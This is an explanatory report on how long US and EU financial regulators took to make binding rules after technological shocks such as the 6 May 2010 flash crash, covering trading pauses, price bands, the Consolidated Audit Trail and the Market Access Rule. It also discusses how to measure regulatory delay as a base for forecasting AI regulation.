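# How quickly financial regulators responded to past technological shocks, and what that implies for AI

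## What counts as a delay, and how financial rules are made

A new technology usually reaches financial markets before anyone has written rules for it. If it then causes publicly visible losses, legislators and regulators respond, and some time later a binding rule takes effect, with penalties for firms that break it. Forecasters who ask when law will bind artificial intelligence often start from the time between the losses and the binding rule in earlier cases. Several of these cases come from finance, including high-speed computer trading, privately negotiated derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) and crypto-assets. Each caused damage with a known date, and regulators then had to decide how to respond.

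Response times varied in those cases. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Thirty-five days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, approved rules that pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move (SEC 2010). In May 2010 it had also proposed the consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders and trades across all US exchanges. The exchanges did not report that system fully built until July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

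Both of those intervals run from the crash to roughly the day the rule took effect, so the gap between them reflects a real difference in delay. Most published figures on regulatory delay are harder to compare because they use different start and end points.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A delay can be measured from the technology's first use, from an early warning, or from the incident. Measuring from first use shows how long a market went without rules, but first uses are hard to date, and there is often no reason to regulate that early. An early warning is an official report, proposal or complaint that named the risk before the harm. Warnings seem more accurate in retrospect than when they were published, because officials also warn of dangers that never arrive and nobody keeps a list of those. The incident is the first event in which the technology caused public, datable harm.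 It is the easiest of the three to identify, although small losses often precede the famous one, so careful people may choose different events.

At the other end of the delay, a proposal is only a draft. Adoption is the day an authority approves or enacts the rule, and application is the day firms first have to comply. Application can come years after adoption, and its date can change. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example. In 2017 the US health department postponed the compliance date of a long-adopted rule on nutrition information in restaurants, shortly before the deadline.

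A rule may not last even after it takes effect. Trade groups can ask a court to strike it down. Congress can overturn it by a resolution that the president signs, after which the agency generally may not issue a substantially similar rule. From 1981 to 2009, every change of party in the White House also brought a request that agencies delay the previous administration's last rules, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). In July 2025, for example, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on who pays for the audit trail but left the system itself intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In November 2026 the SEC itself proposed to end the exchanges' duty to maintain the system and to run the database on its own, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

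An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Banks start to use a pricing program in January 2004. A regulator's staff warn of its flaws in January 2008. In January 2010 the program fails and customers lose money. The regulator proposes a rule in July 2010, adopts it in January 2011 and gives banks until January 2014 to comply. A trade association sues and loses its last appeal in January 2016.

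| Clock starts at | Proposal (July 2010) | Adoption (January 2011) | Application (January 2014) | End of lawsuit (January 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use (January 2004) | 6.5 years | 7 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| Early warning (January 2008) | 2.5 years | 3 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Incident (January 2010) | 0.5 years | 1 year | 4 years | 6 years |

The delays in the table are all correct, but they range from one year (incident to adoption) to ten years (first use to application). People can therefore support the view that regulators are fast, or that they are slow, by choosing which delay to report.

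"Delay" without qualification means the time from incident to application, which is four years in the invented case. These two dates fit the forecaster's question best because firms have to change their conduct on the application date, and public records usually show when an incident happened. But a rule that arrives before any harm has a negative delay, or an undefined one if the harm never comes. A list of cases built around incidents therefore leaves out the occasions on which regulators acted early, and will make them look more reactive than they are.

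### Who can bind a financial firm

Legislation is the most visible way to make financial rules. A US statute normally needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Financial statutes are seldom complete, because Congress tends to leave the detail to agencies. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 put most of the market in swaps, a type of derivative, under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for derivatives markets. Mankad, Michailidis and Kirilenko (2019), in *On the formation of Dodd-Frank Act derivatives regulations*, counted 157 rules that the CFTC proposed over the next three years. Trade publications remarked at the time that the agency was finalising duties to report swaps before it had settled the definition of a swap. When the Act passed, firms could not have known from reading it what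 they would have to do, or when.

Agencies usually write such rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. At the SEC, staff take up a topic because a statute requires it, it is on the chairman's agenda, or something has happened in the market. They draft a text and an economic analysis, and the commissioners vote on whether to propose it. The agency then publishes the draft in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment. Staff consider the comments and revise the draft, the commissioners vote again, and the agency publishes the final rule in the *Federal Register*. The rule generally cannot take effect for another 30 days, or 60 if it is a "major" rule, usually one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.

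The comment period is the only stage that is short and fairly predictable. The SEC allowed between 30 and 92 days for rules issued between 2018 and 2022, according to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *Observations on the SEC's Rulemaking Process* (2025). The economic analysis is harder to speed up. By statute the SEC must consider how a rule will affect efficiency, competition and capital raising, and courts enforce that duty. In the inspector general's survey, about 48 per cent of the 197 staff who had worked on these analyses said they had limited time to obtain and study the data. They had some reason to be careful. No court had struck down an SEC rule from 2018–2022 for poor economic analysis by August 2025, but two appeals courts had questioned the analysis behind several SEC measures from 2023.

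Since February 2025, a presidential order has also required the SEC and other independent commissions to submit significant rules for White House review, as other agencies already did. Earlier SEC timings do not include this step, which may not add much time. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a post on the law blog Legal Planet, compiled figures for five years between 2002 and 2012 and found that formal White House review took 3 to 9 per cent of the total time for the most costly rules. That share excludes any time agencies spend preparing for the review, which nobody has measured.

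An agency can skip the proposal if it finds "good cause", which in practice often means an emergency or a statutory deadline too close to meet. GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 and found that agencies had issued 128, about 11 per cent, without a prior proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, which are binding on publication and open to comment afterwards, and agencies relied on good cause for 82 of the 116. The COVID-19 pandemic accounted for 55 of the 128. None came from the SEC or the CFTC, but GAO's count was meant to cover executive branch agencies and these are independent commissions, so their absence may reflect the scope of the count more than how often they skip proposals.

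Stock exchanges also make binding rules. US law treats each national securities exchange as a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members and answers to the SEC. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, has the same status. The organisation drafts a rule, and the SEC publishes it for comment, then approves or rejects it. The SEC approved the 2010 trading pause this way about three weeks after calling for comments, according to its 4 June statement (SEC, 2010). Rules made this way directly bind only the exchanges and their members.

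In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend and adopt it. An EU regulation binds firms directly in every member state from its application date. A directive requires each member state to pass its own law to the same effect by a deadline, so it can reach firms in different countries at different times. Both often leave technical detail to later standards. For securities markets, the European Securities and Markets Authority drafts these standards and the Commission adopts them. EU legislators therefore often set the application date a year or more after adoption, so a European response can look quick if measured to adoption but slow if measured to application.

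### How long the US procedure takes

When GAO asked agencies in 2008 and 2009 how long their rules took, most had little data. GAO therefore reconstructed the history of 16 significant rules, chosen at random from those that four agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. These rules took just over four years on average from initiation to final publication, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies or all rules.

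The four SEC rules averaged just over a year, compared with five and a half years at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. The SEC figure may not represent financial rulemaking more broadly, because two of the rules concerned mutual funds and the other two concerned shareholder votes and online shareholder forums. None came from the Division of Trading and Markets, which drafts the SEC's rules for exchanges and brokers. The average also can't show whether these four rules were typical or unusually easy.

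GAO also had trouble determining when work on each rule began. Agencies gave their best estimates, and officials acknowledged that staff had sometimes worked on the subject for years before then. The publication dates of the proposed and final rules can be checked, and the time between them ranged from about half a year to nearly five years for the same 16 rules. For most of these rules, the period before the proposal was at least as long as the period after it.

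Two organisations with opposing politics have used larger samples. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants protective rules to arrive sooner, studied "economically significant" rules, a category that nearly matches "major" ones. Its *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports an average of 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for rules completed in 2015 and 3.8 for those completed in the first half of 2016. A study in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, found a median of 401 days for 361 such rules from 2005 to 2014 and concluded that too little stands in the way of new rules.

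Both groups measured from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the twice-yearly list of rules that agencies are working on. Much of the gap between their figures arises because one is a mean and the other a median. If four rules take one year each and a fifth takes ten, the median is one year and the mean is 2.8. The *Regulation* sample is skewed in the same way, with 46 per cent of its rules taking less than a year and 40 of the 361 taking more than five. The two samples also cover different years, and *Regulation* included 22 rules that agencies had issued without proposing them first. Leaving those out raises its median to 440 days.

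A study by Yackee and Yackee, which The Regulatory Review summarised, found a median of twelve months from proposed rule to final rule. This is close to the 401 days, but probably by coincidence, because the study measures a shorter part of the process across a much wider range of rules.

None of these figures is enough to forecast how long firms will go without binding rules after an incident. They all stop at the final rule, before its application date, and none starts at an incident. If an agency waited three years after a crash before putting a rule on its agenda, the figures would leave out those three years. They are a fair guide to the middle part of the delay, which seems to be one to two years for an agency that wants the rule. Agencies can move faster under pressure. The *Regulation* article counts 26 major Dodd-Frank rules that regulators had completed by the end of 2012, less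 than two and a half years after the Act.

### Reference classes, base rates and unfinished cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across that class. For example, a homeowner who wants to know how long a new kitchen will take could ask ten neighbours how long theirs took. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, and if eight of the ten took more than three months, that is a base rate. People use base rates because past cases include the problems that plans for a particular case, such as a builder's estimates for each job, tend to leave out.

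The weak point of forecasting from similar past cases is choosing the cases. If someone in 2009 had used only GAO's 16 rules to forecast how long a new federal rule would take, the SEC's rules would have suggested one year, the full set four years, and the Food and Drug Administration's seven. The forecaster would have had to decide which similarities between rules matter, such as the agency, the subject or the strength of the opposition, and 16 cases provide little evidence for that decision.

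A case is right-censored if regulators had issued no binding rule when observation stopped, so only its minimum delay is known. Suppose regulators issued binding rules one, two and three years after three incidents. A fourth incident has gone nine years without a rule, and a fifth has gone 18 months. The three finished cases average two years, but that average leaves out the slowest case. Counting the fourth case as nine years would also be wrong, because its delay will be longer than that.

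The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier method, which uses each case for as long as its history is known. At one year, one of the five cases gets its rule, so four fifths are still waiting. The fifth case drops out of the count at 18 months, because nobody knows what happens to it afterwards. At two years, one of the remaining three gets a rule, and the share still waiting falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53 per cent. At three years, one of the remaining two does, which leaves about 27 per cent still waiting, whereas counting only the finished cases would give zero. The median delay is therefore three years, compared with two for the finished cases alone.

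Mankad and colleagues applied this method to the CFTC's 157 proposals. By April 2016 the agency had finalised 125 of them, and the other 32 had each been waiting for more than two and a half years. An average over the 125 would have made the agency look faster than it was. The GAO, Public Citizen and *Regulation* figures all have this flaw, because they count only completed rules.

Kaplan-Meier estimates assume that cases still open will go on to behave like others that had waited as long. This assumption fails when an agency gives up on a rule without announcing it, and for years outsiders cannot tell an abandoned rule from a slow one. With only a handful of cases, misclassifying a single rule can move the median by years.

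## High-frequency trading and the 2010 flash crash

High-frequency trading is the use of computer programs that place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second. Firms that do it trade with their own money, often rent space for their computers next to an exchange's, and try to close nearly all their positions by the end of each day. US law has no single definition of the practice. In January 2010 the SEC noted that, by most estimates, such firms accounted for at least half of all trading in US shares.

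Many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference. A firm might bid $20.00 for a share and offer it at $20.01, earning a cent on each share it buys from one investor and sells to another. It loses money if the price falls before it can resell. A ten-cent drop while it holds 1,000 shares loses it $100, which is its profit on 10,000 shares. Firms therefore limit how much their programs may hold, and when prices move sharply the programs sell or stop quoting. Investors get cheaper trading on ordinary days, but these firms may stop buying on a bad day.

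In 2010, little stopped high-frequency traders from suddenly withdrawing from the market. Even firms registered with an exchange as market makers, which had to quote prices continuously, could meet that duty with "stub quotes". These were offers they never expected anyone to accept, such as to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the CFTC released preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They wrote that investors were already nervous about European government debt. The main share indexes had lost about 4 per cent by mid-afternoon on 6 May.

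At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The group used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that the program ignored price and time. The sale took about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same group had needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, because it had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

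A volume target is dangerous because heavy trading does not always mean many willing buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders buy those 900 and pass them among themselves, volume might rise to 30,000, and the program would then sell 2,700 even though no new buyers had arrived. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post that reproduces part of the staff report's summary, identifies this loop as the origin of the crash.

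High-frequency traders bought early on and built up a net holding of about 3,300 E-Mini contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, in competition with a fund's selling program. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

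By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. The staff report treats this as a second, separate liquidity crisis, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and they now had to decide whether the data were real. Some widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others withdrew from the market. Investors' orders to sell at whatever price was available were then filled at stub quotes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels minutes before, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m.

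Exchanges and FINRA cancelled only the trades that were more than 60 per cent away from a reference price, usually the last price before the disruption, so an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not. The exchanges and FINRA had not announced this cut-off beforehand, and the SEC later said market participants could not see how the markets had arrived at it.

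The extent to which high-frequency traders were to blame is still disputed. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause of the day's volatility. *The Flash Crash*, which cites the survey, used audit-trail data from the futures market and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, keeping small holdings and taking more liquidity than they provided. It also found that they appear to have made the fall worse once it began. The operator of the Chicago exchange objected to the official account of the fund's role, pointing out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were about 1.3 per cent of that day's E-Mini volume.

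In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, a form of manipulation known as spoofing, and with contributing to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. The 2010 staff report had not mentioned any such scheme.

### Where to start the clock

People who think regulators were slow can point to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Many people blamed program trading, in which computers send orders for whole baskets of shares at once. Two strategies drew most of the criticism. Index arbitrageurs sold shares whenever futures on the same index were cheaper, and portfolio insurers sold futures as the market fell to limit their clients' losses, which pushed futures prices down further. In January 1988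 a presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady emphasised the role of portfolio insurance and recommended "circuit breakers" that would halt trading in a crash. Economists have disputed this explanation ever since, partly because share prices also collapsed in countries where program trading was rare.

In October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash, the SEC approved market-wide trading halts of one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and two hours if it fell 400. The exchanges later changed the thresholds from points to percentages. On 6 May 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall, and the market did not reach it. Even a fall of that size would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

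A rule followed 12 months after the 1987 crash, but regulators failed to revise it as trading became faster. One could also count from 1987 and conclude that regulators took more than 22 years to protect individual shares from computer-driven selling, but the evidence for that is weaker. The 1987 crash was a separate incident, in which the selling lasted for hours and mostly passed through people on exchange floors.

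A later possible start is 17 September 2009, when the SEC voted to propose a ban on flash orders. The SEC's *Banning Marketable Flash Orders* (2009) explains how they worked. Suppose an investor wants to buy shares at $10, the best price on any market, and the exchange that receives the order has no seller at that price. The exchange would normally have to route the order to one that does. An exception the SEC wrote in 1978 for traders on exchange floors let the exchange first show the order to some of its own members, usually for less than a second. A firm with fast computers could fill the order before the public saw it. The SEC feared a two-tier market in which some traders knew the best available prices before others, and thought flash orders would give traders less reason to display their prices publicly.

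Of 93 commenters, 67 supported the proposed ban on flash orders, according to the SEC's *Elimination of Flash Order Exception from Rule 602 of Regulation NMS* (2010). Nasdaq and BATS, two large exchange operators, had already dropped flash orders voluntarily amid speculation about a ban, as WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Flash, High-Frequency Trading* reports. A ban was harder to decide for options because options exchanges could charge whatever they liked for access to their best prices, and opponents argued that flash orders spared customers those fees. In July 2010 the SEC reopened comments for options alone and asked for data on how often a flashed order that found no taker then missed the best price, a question nobody had answered. Commissioners' offices were still meeting GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm, about the proposal in December 2010, according to the SEC's comment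 file.

The SEC appears never to have adopted the ban or formally withdrawn it. Seventeen years after the proposal, the ban can safely be called abandoned, although nobody could have known that in 2011 or 2012. The proposal was also a poor early warning of the crash, because it concerned fairness between investors, and flash orders have no role in any official account of the events of 6 May.

The crash itself is the best choice of incident because it was the first time high-speed automated trading did public harm on a known day, and nearly every later US rule on the subject refers back to it. However, the fund's selling program did not belong to a high-frequency trader, and the rules that followed bind exchanges, brokers and everyone who trades through them, without restricting high-frequency trading as such. The proposed ban on flash orders came closest to such a restriction.

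### Trading pauses and price bands

SEC chair Mary Schapiro met the heads of the exchanges and FINRA soon after the crash. By 20 May, when Schapiro (2010) testified to the Senate banking committee, they were already working on rules to pause trading in a stock if its price moved too far. The exchanges and FINRA filed the rules, and the SEC approved them on 10 June.

The rule required every US market to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. The pause would give buyers time to notice that the share was cheap, and firms time to check whether their data were right. The rule had to apply to all markets at once because on 6 May the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, and orders had gone to other markets that had not. At first the pauses covered only companies in the S&P 500, as a trial until 10 December 2010. The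 SEC expected the exchanges to start as early as the day after it approved the rule.

The exchanges could act this quickly partly because they did not need a new legal power. They already halted trading in single shares, for example before a company released important news. They also had evidence that a pause could work, because a five-second halt had ended the fall in E-Mini futures. The rule needed only a few numbers and required brokers to do almost nothing. It was also a trial, so the exchanges could correct a bad threshold within months.

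The rule also did not depend on knowing why prices had fallen, because a pause applies in the same way whether a careless sale, a manipulator or a software fault caused the drop. The SEC approved the rule 112 days before its staff published their full account of the crash, and almost five years before prosecutors charged Sarao. A rule aimed at the cause would have had to wait for agreement on what it was, and that agreement is still incomplete.

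The June rule did not cover exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share, although they made up most of the securities with cancelled trades on 6 May. On 10 September the SEC extended the pauses to a list of these funds and to the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, and approved clearer rules for cancelling trades (SEC, 2010). For a share that had triggered a pause, the cut-off now depended on its price: 10 per cent from the trigger price for shares at $25 or less, 5 per cent for those up to $50, and 3 per cent above that. If a $40 share fell to $36 and set off a pause, exchanges would cancel any sale at $34.20 or less. If more than 20 shares were involved and no pause applied, the cut-off was 30 per cent from the reference price, half the distance that exchanges had used on 6 May. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that ended stub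 quotes from 6 December. That month it also adopted the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers' checks before orders reach an exchange. A later rule, Regulation SCI, covers the exchanges' own systems.

A bad trade had to happen before it could trigger a pause, so a typing error could stop trading in a share. The first pause under the new rule, in June 2010, followed mistaken trades in Washington Post shares at about twice their real price. The exchanges and FINRA therefore proposed a replacement for the rule, known as limit up-limit down, in April 2011, and the SEC approved it on 31 May 2012.

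Limit up-limit down sets a moving price band for each share, centred on the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band usually extends 5 per cent above and below that average. It is wider for smaller or cheaper shares and, in the original design, around the opening and close of trading. If a share has averaged $100, no exchange may execute a trade below $95 or above $105. If sellers at $95 cannot find enough buyers, trading can continue at that price for 15 seconds. If unfilled sell orders still remain at $95 after that, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause. A mistaken order to sell at $60 no longer stops the market, because it cannot be executed at that price.

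This was harder to build than a pause because the companies that distribute market prices had to calculate thousands of bands continuously, and every trading venue and many brokers had to change their software to comply. The bands took effect on 8 April 2013 for the largest companies and many exchange-traded funds, and the exchanges extended them to other shares from August 2013. The SEC made the scheme permanent only in 2019, nine years after the crash.

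The SEC approved new thresholds for the market-wide halts from 1988 on the same day as the price bands. The thresholds were set at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500, and also took effect in April 2013. They triggered halts four times in March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Pauses and bands limit the damage from a crash, but they don't help regulators find out who did what, and in 2010 that was slow work. For decades the SEC had sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, which it replaced with an electronic version in the late 1980s. Legal settlements in 1996 and 2000 had forced the industry to build audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options. Neither covered the whole market, and combining records from several systems was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC. The staff took 147 days to publish their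 full reconstruction of the crash, which had lasted less than half an hour.

On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that would follow every order for shares and options from placement to execution or cancellation. Schapiro said it would let regulators track trading across markets in real time. The SEC had already set up a task force on the subject in 2009, as ThinkAdvisor (2010) reported, and the crash sped up the project.

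Two years later, in July 2012, the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for the database, then build and run it together. The SEC published their plan for comment in April 2016 and approved it on 15 November 2016, six and a half years after the crash. No firm had yet reported an order to the database.

The plan required the exchanges to start sending data in November 2017, but they started a year late and in early 2019 replaced the contractor that was building the system. In September 2019 the SEC proposed to hold the exchanges financially accountable and to require them to publish a full implementation plan and quarterly progress reports that senior executives had seen, according to Markets Media's *SEC Proposes Transparency, Accountability to CAT* (2019). In April 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to join in five phases, and the first brokers began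 reporting on 22 June 2020. The exchanges told the SEC on 15 July 2024 that the system was complete.

### Why it took so long

The most obvious reason is money. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the system to cost between $37.5 million and $65 million to build. It actually cost $518 million, according to Sidley, about eight times the upper estimate. Running costs were estimated at $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 put them at more than $248 million. Trading had grown much faster than the SEC expected. The plan had assumed 58 billion records a day, and each extra order and cancellation adds a record that the system has to process, link to others and store.

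The exchanges also had little reason to spend less, since they could pass the bill to others. Under the funding order that the SEC approved in 2023, exchanges and FINRA would pay a third of the costs and brokers two thirds, but an exchange could recover its share through fees on its members, who are brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group for smaller brokers, sued, and on 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order. The judges held that the SEC had let exchanges pass on everything, although the original plan had made them share costs partly so that they would keep costs down. They also faulted the SEC for relying on a 2016 economic analysis when the costs had since multiplied.

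The court delayed the effect of its ruling for 60 days. In September 2025 the SEC moved to cut the system's operating costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The exchanges proposed a new formula the same month, and the SEC approved it in March 2026. The formula lasts two years and splits the system's cost for each trade evenly between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Exchanges still nominally pay one third. The argument over who should pay for the system has lasted longer than the SEC took to adopt Rule 613.

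The 2016 plan also caused privacy problems because it would have stored individual investors' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In March 2020, before the first brokers reported, the SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting these. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals, and in January 2026 it made the changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already held.

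The American Securities Association wanted exactly that. Its president, Chris Iacovella, has called the Consolidated Audit Trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposes Americans to foreign hackers and to government surveillance without a warrant (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The challengers in the 2025 case went further and asked the court to consider whether the database was lawful at all, which it declined to do. A separate class action in Texas also attacks the database. The worry about security is reasonable, since a database of every investor's trades is valuable to thieves and the SEC has had its own lapse with sensitive data.

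But removing the personal data also made the system less useful for its original purpose. Regulators can still see which orders moved a price and which brokers sent them. To identify a broker's customer, they have to go back to older sources, including the electronic questionnaire from the 1980s. The case for keeping the rest of the system is stronger than it was in 2010, because FINRA retired its own audit trail in September 2021 and no other source now gives regulators order-by-order data across markets.

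The exchanges and FINRA wrote both the trading pause rules and the plan for the audit trail, and the SEC approved both, so relying on the exchanges does not seem to explain by itself why the audit trail took longer. The pause cost little and protected the exchanges' business, while the audit trail cost hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly benefited regulators, and required competitors to agree on a design, a contractor and how to pay for it.

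### The proposal to rescind Rule 613

In May 2025 the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a full review of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). He said the database's costs would "one way or another, fall on the shoulders of investors", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC to Review Trade Data Collection* (2025). On 16 April 2026 the SEC issued a concept release, which asks for views before any rule exists, and received hundreds of comments. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* (2026), by SIFMA, the main trade association for large brokers, argues that the SEC should pay for the database from its own budget and eventually abolish the exchanges' plan.

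Atkins accepted much of this. In an August 2026 letter to the committee that runs the system, he told staff to draft a rule rescinding Rule 613 and to look for other ways to fund the system, including money from Congress (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He estimated that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC formally proposed repealing Rule 613. Exchanges and brokers would still have to report substantially the same data, but directly to the SEC or to a body it chooses. They would also have to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, or within one second for clocks used only for manual orders and for allocation reports. Congress would pay for the database. Comments are open until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

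FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe had all supported congressional funding for the system when the SEC asked in April, according to Legis1. Their agreement was unusual after years of fighting over the cost, but it was easier to reach because someone else would pay. Congressional funding would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but the database would then depend on the annual federal budget, and a future Congress that opposed it could cut its money without repealing anything.

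For anyone measuring delay, "rescind" is misleading because a repeal on these terms would change who runs the system and who pays for it, but brokers would still have to report. The case would be different if the SEC dropped the reporting duty too, because regulators would then have spent 14 years building a system and only a few using it.

### The delays

Times in the table run from 6 May 2010, except those for the market-wide halts, which run from 19 October 1987. For the audit trail, the adoption date is when Rule 613 was adopted, and the application date is the day the first brokers had to report. The exchanges announced that the system was complete 5,184 days after the flash crash, or just over 14 years.

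| Rule | Adopted | First applied | Incident to adoption | Incident to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halts | October 1988 | October 1988 | about 12 months | about 12 months |
| Pauses for S&P 500 shares | 10 June 2010 | 11 June 2010 | 35 days | 36 days |
| Pauses for the Russell 1000 and some funds | 10 September 2010 | mid-September 2010 | 127 days | about 130 days |
| Price bands | 31 May 2012 | 8 April 2013 | 756 days | 1,068 days (35 months) |
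| Consolidated Audit Trail | 18 July 2012 | 22 June 2020 | 804 days | 3,700 days (121 months) |

The table omits the proposed ban on flash orders because the SEC never adopted it. Treating the proposal as still pending, rather than abandoned, would add a case with a delay of at least 17 years since it was made.

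## Algorithmic trading rules in the United States and Europe

Trading pauses and price bands apply to all trading in a share after its price has moved. Algorithmic trading rules apply earlier, to the firms whose programs send orders and the exchanges that receive them. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when to place an order, at what price or in what quantity. This includes high-frequency trading, but also much slower programs such as the one that sold futures for the mutual fund group on 6 May 2010.

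Most of these rules rely on pre-trade risk controls, which are automatic checks on each order before it reaches an exchange. One check rejects orders priced far from the current market price, and another rejects unusually large orders. A third adds up what a firm or customer has already bought and sold, and blocks new orders once the total passes a limit. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes an error that a price check could have prevented. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities, a large Japanese broker, meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. Mizuho could not cancel the resulting trade under the exchange's rules and lost heavily.

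A human supervisor is too slow to stop a faulty trading program before it places a large number of orders. The SEC gave the hypothetical example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If its owner takes two minutes to notice the fault, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### The Market Access Rule

Only brokers can be members of a US exchange, so a hedge fund has to trade through one. By 2010 many brokers let customers with fast computers send orders under the broker's own identification code. Some of these orders passed through the broker's systems, while others went straight to the exchange, an arrangement known as sponsored access. Some brokers ran no checks on the orders that went straight to the exchange, which traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for all these trades but might not know about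 them until later.

The Market Access Rule ended naked access. It requires a broker to run pre-trade checks on all orders sent under its code, including its own, and to keep those checks under its direct control, with narrow exceptions. The checks must reject orders that look like mistakes or that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each year the broker must review how well the checks work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The broker sets the limits itself, but its controls must be "reasonably designed" to contain the risk.

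The SEC published the proposal on 26 January 2010, 100 days before the flash crash, and comments closed on 29 March. The SEC received 47 letters, nearly all supporting the proposal's aim, and adopted the rule largely unchanged on 3 November 2010. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, but two weeks before that date the SEC postponed part of the rule until 30 November. FindKnowDo reported at the time that the postponed part included the credit and capital limits for all securities.

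Measuring the delay from the crash gives 14 months, which is misleading because the SEC had drafted the rule and finished taking comments before the crash. The final text cites the crash as a striking example of how fast prices can move, but the crash cannot be the reason the SEC started work.

The proposal lists several smaller incidents that could serve as the starting point instead. On 30 September 2008 a single firm's erroneous orders sent Google shares down by as much as 93 per cent late in the day, and Nasdaq had to cancel trades and correct the closing price. In September 2009 Southwest Securities, a broker, announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit. The exchange had sent warnings during the day, but the trading continued until the close. On 4 January 2010 mistaken trades cut the share price of Rambus, a technology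 company, by about 35 per cent.

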